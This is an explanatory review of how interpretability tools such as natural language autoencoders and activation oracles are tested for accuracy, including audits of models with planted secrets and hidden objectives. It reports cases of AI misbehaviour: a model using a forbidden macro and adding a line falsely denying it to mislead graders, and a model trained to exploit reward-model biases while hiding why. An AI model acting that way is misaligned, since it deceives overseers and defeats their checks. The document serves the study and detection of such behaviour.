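Measured awareness moves in the expected direction, but this doesn't show that the measure is calibrated. A calibrated measure would give 26% only if the model recognised the test in 26% of cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that they don't claim calibration, and they describe as arbitrary the rule of flagging a transcript for any one of 50 tokens.

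A short calculation shows how much the rule matters. Suppose each token's text has an independent 0.6% chance of mentioning a test. The share of flagged transcripts is then $1 - 0.994^n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens sampled:

| Tokens sampled per transcript | Transcripts flagged |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6% |
| 50 | 26% |
| 500 | 95% |

The model is the same in every row. The percentages can still show whether one set of prompts provokes more awareness than another if the responses and the sampling are similar.

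On the blackmail test, the measure was clearly too low, because it found less awareness of being tested than the model had expressed in its own words. One reason is that remarks about being tested take up only a few of the thousands of tokens in the responses. But even the texts for tokens right next to these remarks didn't mention a test. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that the model took a situation to be real.

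Sampling more tokens quickly becomes impractical. Each text is about 500 tokens long, so writing one for every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about 5 million tokens. In the Qwen study, averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and writing one text for the average made it easier to detect invented information that ran over a whole passage, until the window grew longer than the passage. Averaging also made it harder to detect a secret word that showed up mainly at one point.

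### The tool that returned 492

Anthropic's researchers advise reading the texts for themes, because individual statements are often false. They give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens and try to confirm them by another method before relying on them. Two investigations from the audit of Opus 4.6 show how this works.

When the rigged code-running tool returned 492, the model reported the correct answer, 491, as though the tool had returned it. The worrying explanation was that the model meant to deceive the user, and Anthropic began to investigate this possibility after finding active SAE features related to bugs and deception.

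The researchers then built an attribution graph, which estimates how features influence one another and the output. The graph contained two competing routes. One led from the tool's result through a feature for "ends in 92". The other, which was stronger, led from the original question, where the model had already computed the answer, through a feature for "ends in 91". The model had apparently used its own earlier calculation instead of the tool's result.

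The NLA texts fit this account. They refer to deception where the model misreports the result, but not at the tokens before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the discrepancy but did not plan to deceive. When they had the model continue the conversation as the user, it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?", which also suggests that it represented the report as wrong.

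The two published accounts differ on the order of events. In the system card, the attribution graph reveals the harmless explanation, and texts from what Anthropic then called an "activation oracle" support the later part of the story. In the May paper, the NLA texts suggest the explanation and the graph confirms it. The order matters because an explanation that predicts a later result has passed a harder test than one that fits a result already known. The graph is also an estimate that depends on feature descriptions. Switching off the "ends in 91" feature and checking whether the model then reports 492 would test the explanation directly.

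### Answers in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. When one user wrote that they were drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room, the model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" was probably not the cause. The NLA texts mentioned Russian several words before "vodka" appeared, and an SAE feature for Russia became active at the same early point. The model also still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

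They then counted language names in the texts for five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each one, the right language appeared in the texts long before the model wrote in it, and other foreign languages hardly appeared. The model seemed to have inferred from very slight clues that the user's native language was not English.

This suggested a fault in the training data. If someone had translated users' messages into English but left the answers untranslated, the model would have learned to guess a message's original language. The researchers searched the data and found such examples.

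This is the more convincing of the two cases, because the confirmation came from outside the model and the researchers knew from the explanation what to look for. It still doesn't show that the faulty examples caused the whole problem. Showing that would require training a version without them. We also can't tell how much the NLA contributed, because someone who saw only English questions with Russian answers might have thought of checking the translations too.

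### Explanations as hypotheses

Comparing someone who uses such a tool with someone who has no access to the model's activations would show what the tool adds. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on a large scale in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They built an automated system that finds odd behaviour in a model's responses, edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It always saw the transcript, and in some conditions it could also make five queries to an NLA, an SAE or an activation oracle.

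None of these tools improved the predictions for either of the two target models or any of the three families of predicting models. In one case, the names of some parameters misled a model into writing faulty code, and the NLA text helped identify the cause. But in other cases the texts were misleading or left out what mattered. They usually mentioned both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, which the predictor could already see in the transcript, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

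Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of the behaviours were simple, whereas audits often deal with more complex ones and with unusually striking texts. Their experiment also measures how much the tools help on average. An investigator who can test ten ideas needs only one of them to be right, so a tool that is often wrong may still be useful for suggesting experiments, though much less so to someone who can't run them. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on these tools only as "suggestive evidence".

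Many statements about what a model believed include a claim about why it acted as it did. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (stored sequences of commands) in a task. It used one anyway and added a line to its code declaring that it hadn't. The NLA texts described the line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work. If that is why the model added it, the line should appear less often when the model has good reason to think nobody will grade the result. Researchers can test this by changing the prompt.

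## Checking whether a text that rebuilds an internal state is true of it

Testing a claim about why a model acted takes an experiment, but NLA texts also contain many claims about the input, which anyone with the transcript can check. Many of these are false. For the couplet about the carrot, some texts referred to an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", which wasn't in the input. Fluent but false claims like this are called confabulations. Confabulations about the input cast doubt on the claims that are hard to check, because the same verbalizer produces both.

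### What the developers found

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text, such as a passage about Korean historical records, to see what kinds of claims are false. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked whether the input text supported each claim and sorted the claims by how specific they were.

| Kind of claim | Example | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The content concerns records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
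| Named entity | The text mentions a historical figure called Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

About three in four details in these texts are therefore false, though most of the false ones were related to the passage. One text, for example, mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of royal annals that the passage didn't refer to.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated texts for the last ten tokens of each passage and found that claims about the final token were more often true when they also appeared at the earlier tokens. This may be partly because themes recur more easily than details and are more often right anyway. A verbalizer with a fixed habit could also repeat the same mistake at every token.

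The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though this difference should have favoured true claims and gradually reduced confabulation. The deletion results were also noisy, so the reconstructor can't reliably show whether an individual claim is true.

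In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld point to another result of the deletion test, that deleting a false claim harmed the reconstruction more if the claim was related to the passage than if it was unrelated. They argue that if the reconstructor responded to truth, all false claims would count the same. The result suggests that it responds to how close a claim's wording is to the content of the activation. True claims help most because they are usually the closest, but false claims that come close also help.

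### Rising confabulation in open models

The flat rate may not hold for other models. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained NLAs for three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. In all three, the share of claims that the input didn't support rose during training, and the number of writing defects, such as unfinished sentences and contradictions, also rose.

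Lek and colleagues combined the two measures into an index, whose correlation with FVE was between 0.78 and 0.96. Any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, so this doesn't show that better reconstruction requires more confabulation, and they leave that question open.

One of their examples shows how false claims might help reconstruction. The input gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA text gave three other names, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong and contradict one another, but two of the surnames resemble the right one. Several close guesses together may locate the activation better than a single guess. This would also explain why reconstruction got worse in the tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues when a language model rewrote the texts to remove contradictions.

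Lek and colleagues tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and found that 76% to 93% of the NLAs' claims were unsupported or contradicted. This measure is strict because it counts a claim as unsupported if the input neither states nor implies it. A correct claim about a rhyme the model was planning would probably be counted as unsupported.

### Starting an NLA on false descriptions

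Before reinforcement learning, an NLA learns from Claude's guesses about what a model might represent. Lek and colleagues cite an experiment that tested how much these guesses matter by training several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code, changing only the guesses. The researchers who ran it call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the input text. "Supported" is a clearer word for what they measured, because a false detail can also be plausible in the usual sense of being convincing.

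For the main comparison, Claude had to write statements that were related to the text but completely false. One text advertised a workshop on Latin American textile pictures and broke off after the word "wheat". Claude's description placed the origin of the craft in Portuguese fishing villages and connected the wheat with Japanese pottery. However, the descriptions weren't entirely false, because Claude almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly.

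The researchers then used 1,000 new texts to compare this NLA with one trained on normal guesses. Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations into claims and scored each one it could judge from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims supported after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
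| Claims supported after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two finished NLAs rebuild activations almost equally well, but one makes about eleven times as many supported claims as the other. Someone who knew only the FVE couldn't tell which was which. During reinforcement learning, the false-start NLA became slightly more accurate, but the normal one lost almost two thirds of its supported claims while its FVE rose.

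One test text was about strength training and ended partway through "exercise", at "exer". The normal NLA described it as marketing for exercise and rehabilitation, which is partly right. The false-start NLA described a book about exercise, which is wrong. Both descriptions correctly identified the final "exer", but most of their other details were made up.

The final token may explain much of the similarity in FVE. Earlier work found that the last paragraph of an NLA text, which describes that token, matters far more for reconstruction than the other paragraphs. When the researchers trained another NLA using only the last paragraph of Claude's guesses, it reached an FVE of 0.67. The other possibility is that the false claims vary with the input in a regular way, so the reconstructor can learn what each one stands for.

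Two control experiments support the method. In one, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably repeated it. Within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the total, the sentence had disappeared from every explanation.

In the other control, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing a list to the city's merchant networks. The share of explanations that mentioned Carthage fell to 9% within 100 rounds and to 0.6% within 200. At the end, 2 of 1,000 explanations mentioned it, neither with affection. The example the researchers give is about Carthage College.

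So training does remove some biases that come from the warm start, probably because an explanation is limited to 150 tokens. A sentence about Carthage that appears every time takes up space without helping the reconstructor identify the activation. A false claim that changes with the activation does help, so there is no reason for training to remove it.

These results all come from one small, fairly old model, and the researchers used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic did. Their best NLA was also much less accurate than the Opus 4.6 NLA, whose texts had the higher rates of supported claims given above. But the Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE, 0.61, which is further evidence that FVE is a poor guide to accuracy.

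### A small code book

A false text can rebuild an activation perfectly if the verbalizer and reconstructor share a code book. Suppose an activation can carry only four things, and the book has one phrase for each. The verbalizer looks up the activation and writes the phrase, and the reconstructor looks up the phrase to recover the activation.

| What the activation carries | Phrase in the accurate book | Phrase in the shuffled book |
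|---|---|---|
| Praise for the acting | "Praise for the acting" | "A complaint about the price" |
| Praise for the director | "Praise for the director" | "Praise for the acting" |
| A summary of the plot | "A summary of the plot" | "Praise for the director" |
| A complaint about the price | "A complaint about the price" | "A summary of the plot" |

Both books give an FVE of 1, although every phrase in the accurate book is true and every phrase in the shuffled book is false. All $4! = 24$ ways to assign the four phrases rebuild the activations perfectly, but every phrase is true in only one of them, and every phrase is false in nine.

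An NLA is more likely to end up with some of these books than others. The warm start puts it close to the accurate book, and the Kullback–Leibler penalty discourages it from moving far away. The reconstructor is also a language model already trained on English, so it learns the usual meaning of "praise" more easily than an arbitrary one. But these influences are separate from the reconstruction score, which is the same for all 24 books.

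Even with an accurate book, a text can identify an activation with very little true information. Ten independent yes-or-no facts, each true of half the activations, can distinguish $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ of them. This may explain why the texts in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) almost always led back to the right activation out of 1,000, even though they often changed names and objects. In one example, a problem about Alice giving away apples became a text about Sarah giving away marbles. The text still correctly described a woman giving someone a number of objects, which may have been enough to pick out the activation.

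### Identifying a state and describing what it does

Claims about the model's processing raise a further problem. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a text that describes a state as active on apologetic words, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model's decision to soften bad news. The first part of the description identifies the state, while the second characterizes it, describing what it does.

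If the reconstructor can rebuild the activation equally well from the apologetic words alone, removing the part about bad news leaves the score unchanged. Someone could also replace that part with a false account, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The score would change only as far as the new wording shifted the reconstructed activation, whether or not the account was true. Researchers could test the two accounts by altering the state, because each predicts a different change in the model's output.

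A text can be true of an internal state without characterizing it in a way that helps explain the model's answer. When Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, researchers found that it represented Texas before answering "Austin". Replacing the Texas feature with one for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". Both "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" refer to Texas, but only the first helps explain how the model got from Dallas to Austin. Šekrst and Geld point out that both phrases would get the same score if a reconstructor recovered only the idea of Texas.

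They apply this distinction to evaluation awareness too. When Anthropic's researchers made prompts look more or less like tests, measured awareness rose or fell as expected. Something in the model evidently responds to the difference, but that something could be a representation of artificial-looking prompts or of benchmark formatting. Calling it a belief that a test is under way is a characterization, and these experiments don't distinguish it from the alternatives.

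Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did intervene on the model, by changing "rabbit" to "mouse" or "reward" to "penalty" in a text and steering with the difference between the two reconstructions. Šekrst and Geld accept that the words refer to something in the model, but say that the evidence for its role comes from the steering, not the reconstruction score. The steering formula also divides the difference by its length, so an edit that hardly changes the reconstruction gets the same strength as one that changes it a lot. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that the original word contributed much to the score.

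### Rivals that differ in one claim

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, by Denamganaï, measures the gap between identification and accuracy by using an NLA's own reconstructor as a judge. The judge turns a text into an activation and measures its cosine similarity to the real one. This test strongly favors the NLA, because the reconstructor was trained with the verbalizer and the judge can compare its result with the real activation, which a human reader never sees.

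The experiment used one released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and one activation from each of 40 conversations. For each activation, the judge compared the original NLA text with two kinds of rival:

- Texts written for activations from other conversations. The original won all 320 comparisons.
- Copies of the original with one claim changed so that it no longer matched the conversation. The original won 60.2% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

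For the rivals with one changed claim, the standard error was 6.7% across 35 conversations. The 95% interval is therefore

$0.602 \pm 1.96 \times 0.067 \approx 0.47 \text{ to } 0.73$

This range includes chance, so the judge may be unable to tell the texts apart. It also includes 70%, which would be modest but useful. Replacing one word without deliberately making a claim false gave results between 48% and 51%, so there may be a weak response to meaning.

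In one conversation, the only change replaced "trademark" with "copyright" in a description of the user's field, which made the description false. Changes like this moved the reconstruction further from the real activation by only 0.06 degrees on average. Light paraphrases that kept every claim moved it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much, so rewording a true text increased the error more than making it false with a small edit. Using a text from another conversation moved it by about 24 degrees.

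The 60.2% is harder to interpret than it looks, because Denamganaï had to assume that the original texts were true. If the NLA had already invented the claim that was changed, the comparison was between two false claims, and neither deserved to win. Suppose only a fifth of the changed claims were true to begin with. A judge that always recognised a true claim and otherwise guessed would win

$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 60\%$

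of the comparisons. A fifth isn't an unreasonable guess, since Lek and colleagues found that more than 90% of the claims from Anthropic's NLA for the same model were unsupported. The low score could therefore reflect false claims in the original texts as well as a reconstructor that can't recognise true ones. Either would be bad news for someone who relies on individual claims.

The experiment is also limited to one NLA and to changed claims about the conversation. Denamganaï notes that the judge might do better or worse on claims about what the model plans or intends. A language model confirmed that the meaning had changed in only 48% of the rivals with one changed claim, so Denamganaï had to leave out the rest. Denamganaï also didn't test a judge that reads only the transcript, which would be a useful comparison.

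### Changing claims, true or false

Another experiment avoids the assumption that the original texts are true. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether reconstruction depends on a claim at all. If $z$ is an NLA text and $z_{\neg c}$ is the same text with claim $c$ changed to a false alternative, the effect of the claim is

$\Delta \tilde{r}(c) = \tilde{r}(z) - \tilde{r}(z_{\neg c})$

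where $\tilde{r}$ is reconstruction quality on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Dingeto applied this to 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The texts scored 0.84 on average, but changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 in only 2.1% of cases. With a cut-off of 0.02, the share was still only 4.2%.

These figures are lower bounds because the method can miss claims that matter. In a control, it detected topics known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the corrected share would still be small, at about $2.1 / 0.28 = 7.5\%$.

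Reconstruction held up under paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so the score seems to depend more on the overall gist than on any one fact. Probes recovered specific facts from the activations only about a third as well as the gist, so many of the details may not be in the activations. A verbalizer that has learned to write detailed paragraphs would then have to make up those details, and the score hardly changes if they are wrong.

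Dingeto found something closer to the shuffled code book in small artificial models. The models processed stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, so the correct description of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, which are false phrases that the reconstruction depends on. In one case, the code used a part of the description about something the model hadn't read yet.

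To confirm this, Dingeto ran the same texts through a separately trained reconstructor. In the parts with private codes, the share of claims that reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. The share stayed high for true claims, so the drop wasn't just due to a weaker reconstructor.

The released NLAs show less sign of private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the texts, or translating them into French, only slightly reduced FVE. Denamganaï found that having another model rewrite a text typically worsened the reconstruction 2.1% as much as using a text from a different conversation, although the figure was above 25% for 5% of the rewrites.

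But these tests can detect only codes that depend on exact wording. In the shuffled code book, "a complaint about the price" stands for praise of the acting. A paraphrase or a French translation would still describe a complaint, so a reconstructor that relies on meaning would return the same activation even though the entry is false. Detecting such codes requires comparing the texts with the input or another reliable source.

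### Useful texts with false claims

Despite these failures, there is evidence that NLA texts are useful. They helped Anthropic find causes such as the faulty translations behind the Russian answers. Lek and colleagues also measured usefulness directly by giving NLA texts to a language model that couldn't see the input. They asked it questions about the input, including its topic, sentiment and grammar, and asked it to pick the real continuation from ten candidates. The table shows the results for Anthropic's four released NLAs.

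| Model explained | Claims not supported | Questions answered correctly | Continuation identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

A text can be informative even if most of its claims are unsupported. For example, a text that wrongly says a review praises *Jaws* still lets a reader conclude that the review is positive and about a film. A reader needs only the subject and a few other clues to pick out one continuation among ten.

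But the texts contain more than broad themes. Lek and colleagues also compared each text with one for a closely related input that had a different answer, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They measured how many times more probability the reader gave to the correct answer when it had the right text. Early in training, this ratio rose from about 2 or 3 to between 3 and 11, depending on the model. So the texts became more informative about specific differences, although the same training also made more of their claims unsupported.

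NLAs are more useful when nobody knows which question to ask, but a probe is often better for someone who already knows what to look for. Chalnev found that a probe identified sentiment correctly 88.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for GPT-5 reading the texts. In arithmetic problems with two-digit answers, a probe recovered the first digit every time, while the texts contained it about half the time. These results come from an early version of the method, but they show that a text can leave out information that the activation contains.

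These results support the advice of Anthropic's researchers to read the texts for recurring themes. Claims about the model's plans and reasons are the hardest to judge. They can be broad, like themes, but nobody can check them against the input, so the rates of supported claims don't apply to them.

Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions for using claims about a model's internal states as evidence. Researchers should test a sample of characterizations by intervening on the model. They should report claims that identify a state separately from claims about what it does, and mark untested claims as hypotheses. The standard should be stricter when a mistake would do more harm, so in a safety audit a characterization would have to pass an intervention test before auditors entered it in the record.

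They also want the rate of false claims about the input reported as a lower bound on the rate of false claims about processing. This is a sensible warning, but the bound isn't proven, because a verbalizer might be more accurate about a strongly represented plan than about a name in the input.

Šekrst and Geld worry most that independent checks are hardest where auditors need them most. Anthropic could look for faulty translations in its training data, but if an NLA text suggests that a deployed model has a hidden goal, nobody has a record of the model's real goals to check the text against. Researchers have such a record only for models in which they planted the goal themselves.

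## Trying explanation methods on models with planted facts

If researchers choose what a model will hide, or why it will give an answer, they know the correct explanation before anyone looks for it. Eshuijs and colleagues did this on a small scale by putting actors' names into their classifier's training reviews. When such a name changes the classifier's answer, an explanation that omits the name is unfaithful. A grader who knows about the planted names can check for this omission without judging how well the explanation reads.

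### Ways of planting a fact

Compiled networks provide the most complete records of what a model computes. Researchers derive the weights from a short program instead of training them on examples, so they know every step of the computation. But these networks are small and orderly, so a method that explains them may still fail on a trained language model.

Model editing changes individual facts in a trained language model. Researchers can alter the weights so that the model treats Berlin as the capital of France, or they can state the false fact in the prompt.

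Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, can teach a model a secret word that it hints at but never writes, or an objective that shapes many of its answers. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used several training techniques to build AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Asking the models directly doesn't reveal these behaviours.

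A secret word planted in a model can test claims about what information an activation contains. An edited fact or a hidden objective can also test claims about why the model gave an answer, but only if the model uses what was planted. Otherwise, it might give the expected answer for some other reason, and the explanation treated as correct would be wrong.

### Testing the faithfulness metrics

The two metrics that Dhaini and colleagues compared disagreed on about half of all explanations, and without a known cause nobody could say which was right. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, planted the cause. Their simplest task works like this:

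1. Take a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?"
2. Make two edited versions of a model. In one, Rihanna is a researcher, and in the other she is a lawyer. Both versions should answer "no".
3. Write an explanation for each version: "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" and "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer".
4. Apply a metric to both explanations, using the version in which she is a researcher, and see which explanation scores higher.

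The explanations differ by one word and are equally convincing to anyone who doesn't know about the edits, so a metric can't find the faithful one by judging plausibility. The diagnosticity of a metric is its average result over $N$ such pairs:

$D = \dfrac{1}{N}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i$

Here $d_i$ is 1 if the faithful explanation scores higher, 0 if it scores lower, and 0.5 if the two tie. A metric that scores at random gets 0.5.

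Most chain-of-thought metrics damage the chain and measure how far the model's confidence in its answer falls. Early Answering cuts the chain short, Filler Tokens replaces it with dots, and Adding Mistakes inserts errors. Paraphrasing instead rewords the chain, which should leave the confidence unchanged if the chain is faithful. CC-SHAP compares the causes of the answer with the causes of the explanation.

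Zaman and Srivastava tested these metrics on Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using tasks in fact-checking, analogies, object counting and multi-step reasoning. The last column shows the average of the eight results for each metric.

| Metric | Fact-checking, Qwen | Fact-checking, Gemma | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.56 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.55 |
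| Adding Mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.51 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.49 |
| Early Answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.46 |

These results don't support their summary's claim that Filler Tokens is the best metric overall. It did very well on fact-checking with Qwen, but with Gemma it ranked the unfaithful explanation higher 72% of the time. Paraphrasing was the most consistent metric. It scored above 0.5 in all eight cases but never above 0.61, and only five scores were significantly better than chance. No metric was significantly better than chance on the task with several reasoning steps. The researchers also tried some of the metrics on Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters and found no clear trend with size.

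CC-SHAP leads because of its score of 0.939 on the analogies with Gemma, where the edits had probably failed to plant the facts. Without the analogies, Paraphrasing scores slightly higher than CC-SHAP. Zaman and Srivastava checked their edits by measuring how probable each explanation was under the edited model, which should assign a higher probability to the faithful one. It nearly always did for fact-checking, but did so less than half the time for analogies, probably because those edits contradicted very well-known facts about capital cities.

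Two coarse metrics, including the original counterfactual test, scored between 0 and 0.08. These results more likely come from counting ties as losses than from the metrics almost always rating the wrong explanation higher. Such metrics usually give both explanations the same mark, which should earn 0.5 under the formula. If ties were counted as losses, that largely explains the finding that graded scores work much better than yes-or-no ones. For Filler Tokens on fact-checking with Qwen, the graded score got 0.824 and the yes-or-no score got 0.008.

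The researchers also supplied the explanations themselves, because the models' own explanations often failed to mention the planted facts. In the main experiments, they planted each fact by stating it in the prompt. When they edited Qwen's weights instead, scores were lower, but the pattern across metrics was similar. Still, the results are a good reason not to rely on any single metric to choose between explanations.

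### Activation oracles and secret words

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. An NLA, which learns by rebuilding activations from text, writes whatever its training favoured, whereas a user can ask an oracle about one thing. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles for Claude Haiku 3.5 and three open models on about a million examples of three kinds:

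- questions about the instructions that the target model had received, such as what tone they told it to take
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
- predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations the oracle receives

The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation. Early in the oracle's computation, a short program adds the target model's activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at that token, after rescaling $v$ to the same length:

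$h' = h + \|h\|\,\dfrac{v}{\|v\|}$

Training is cheap compared with that of an NLA. The oracle for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours on one high-end processor.

The oracles learned only from activations of the original models, and Karvonen and colleagues then applied them to versions fine-tuned to conceal information. Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B each played Taboo, a guessing game in which the model hints at a secret word without writing it. Other versions of Gemma answered as if the user were a man, or a woman, but denied knowing the user's gender. Versions of Llama 3.3 70B followed an instruction written in base64, a simple code, and never revealed it.

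The oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. For the coded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracle beat every earlier method that reads a model's internals on all three secrets. But on one secret it did worse than starting the user's message with words like "The secret is" and letting the model complete it, which needs no access to the internals.

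An oracle's answers also depend on the wording of the question. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each task and used separate prompts to choose the better one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings changed the scores by up to 10%. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't tell which wording works best.

NLAs can find secret words too. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran the same input through a Taboo model and the model it came from, subtracted one activation from the other, and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions contained the secret word for most of the Taboo models. The researchers also checked that an NLA can describe sums and differences of activations by giving it analogies such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". It named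 the right word 80% to 87% of the time at the most informative token, and hardly ever mentioned the subtracted word.

### How far to trust an oracle's answer

An oracle that is right a fifth of the time would still be useful if it could indicate which of its answers were right. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways to measure an oracle's confidence on the Taboo task. The four oracles it tested, for Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, were right on 17% to 65% of the samples.

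| Source of the confidence | Result |
|---|---|
| The oracle's probabilities for 20 listed words | Best at separating right answers from wrong ones |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | Best calibrated when the oracle answers freely |
| Probability of the words in one answer | About as good as sampling, after rescaling on known cases |
| The oracle's probabilities for five labels, from "very low" to "very high" | Some useful signal |
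| A number that the oracle writes when asked | No useful signal |

In one case, the oracle for Qwen3.6-27B gave one right and one wrong answer about a model whose secret word was "blue", and it claimed 100% confidence in both. Confidence measured by agreement among 20 samples was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. On average, this oracle stated higher confidence when it was wrong. These results suggest ignoring a model's stated confidence, which is itself a self-explanation.

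Scoring listed words also made the oracles more accurate, in one case more than twice as accurate as free answers. Torrielli and colleagues explain that general words such as "secret" otherwise take probability away from the right one. But if the real secret isn't on the list, the oracle still divides 100% of its confidence among wrong words. An auditor can list 20 nouns for a guessing game but probably not every objective a model might have.

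Agreement among samples doesn't require a list, and five known secret words were enough to set how varied the samples should be. Each method was tested on 6,000 samples from only 20 words, so it's uncertain how well the calibration would hold for other kinds of secrets.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

A hidden objective is closer to what safety auditors worry about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit reward models, which score answers during training in place of human judges. The researchers had first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that lists 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some are harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others are dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them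 and conceal the reason. The remaining five help check that the objective was planted successfully, because a model that also acts on those must be drawing on the documents and not just on 47 separate habits.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective, and three found it. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke the behaviour, and searches of the training data.

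Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an automated auditor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate the model. The auditor could always question the model, and in some runs it also had an NLA, an SAE, a search of the training data, or some combination of these. It succeeded if its report established that the model knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a rubric that two of the researchers had adjusted until it matched their verdicts on 22 reports.

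According to Anthropic's summary, auditors without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and found text describing the behaviour as a known reward-model bias.

With the training data, the results depended on which part the auditor could search:

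- When it could search everything, NLAs raised the success rate.
- When it could search only the earlier stage, which contained the invented documents, it often searched for "reward model" and found them almost at once. NLAs didn't help here. The auditor also did better than with the full data, because it tended to look for the fault in the later stages.

SAEs didn't reliably help in any condition. They had features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias. This result applies to SAEs trained on general text. In earlier work, auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents.

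The comparison between the two tools is uneven for the same reason. The NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so it had already been trained on the documents, while the SAE had not. A developer auditing its own model could also start from a copy, so this advantage is legitimate in practice, but it leaves open whether the NLA found the objective in the activations or had already learned it from the documents.

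At a success rate of 12% to 15%, an auditor would also have trouble telling correct reports from plausible wrong ones. Suppose each run has an independent 13% chance of success. Then 20 runs would have a 94% chance of including at least one correct report ($1 - 0.87^{20} \approx 0.94$), but on average about 17 of the 20 would be wrong. The graders could pick out the correct ones because they knew the answer. An auditor of an ordinary model would have to test the rival explanations by experiment.

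### Inferring the answer from the text

A model that describes activations can give correct answers without revealing anything about the target model. Much of the input text can be recovered from the activations, and the describing model can answer from that text and what it learned in training. Researchers can control for this by giving the describing model only the input text and the question, without the activations.

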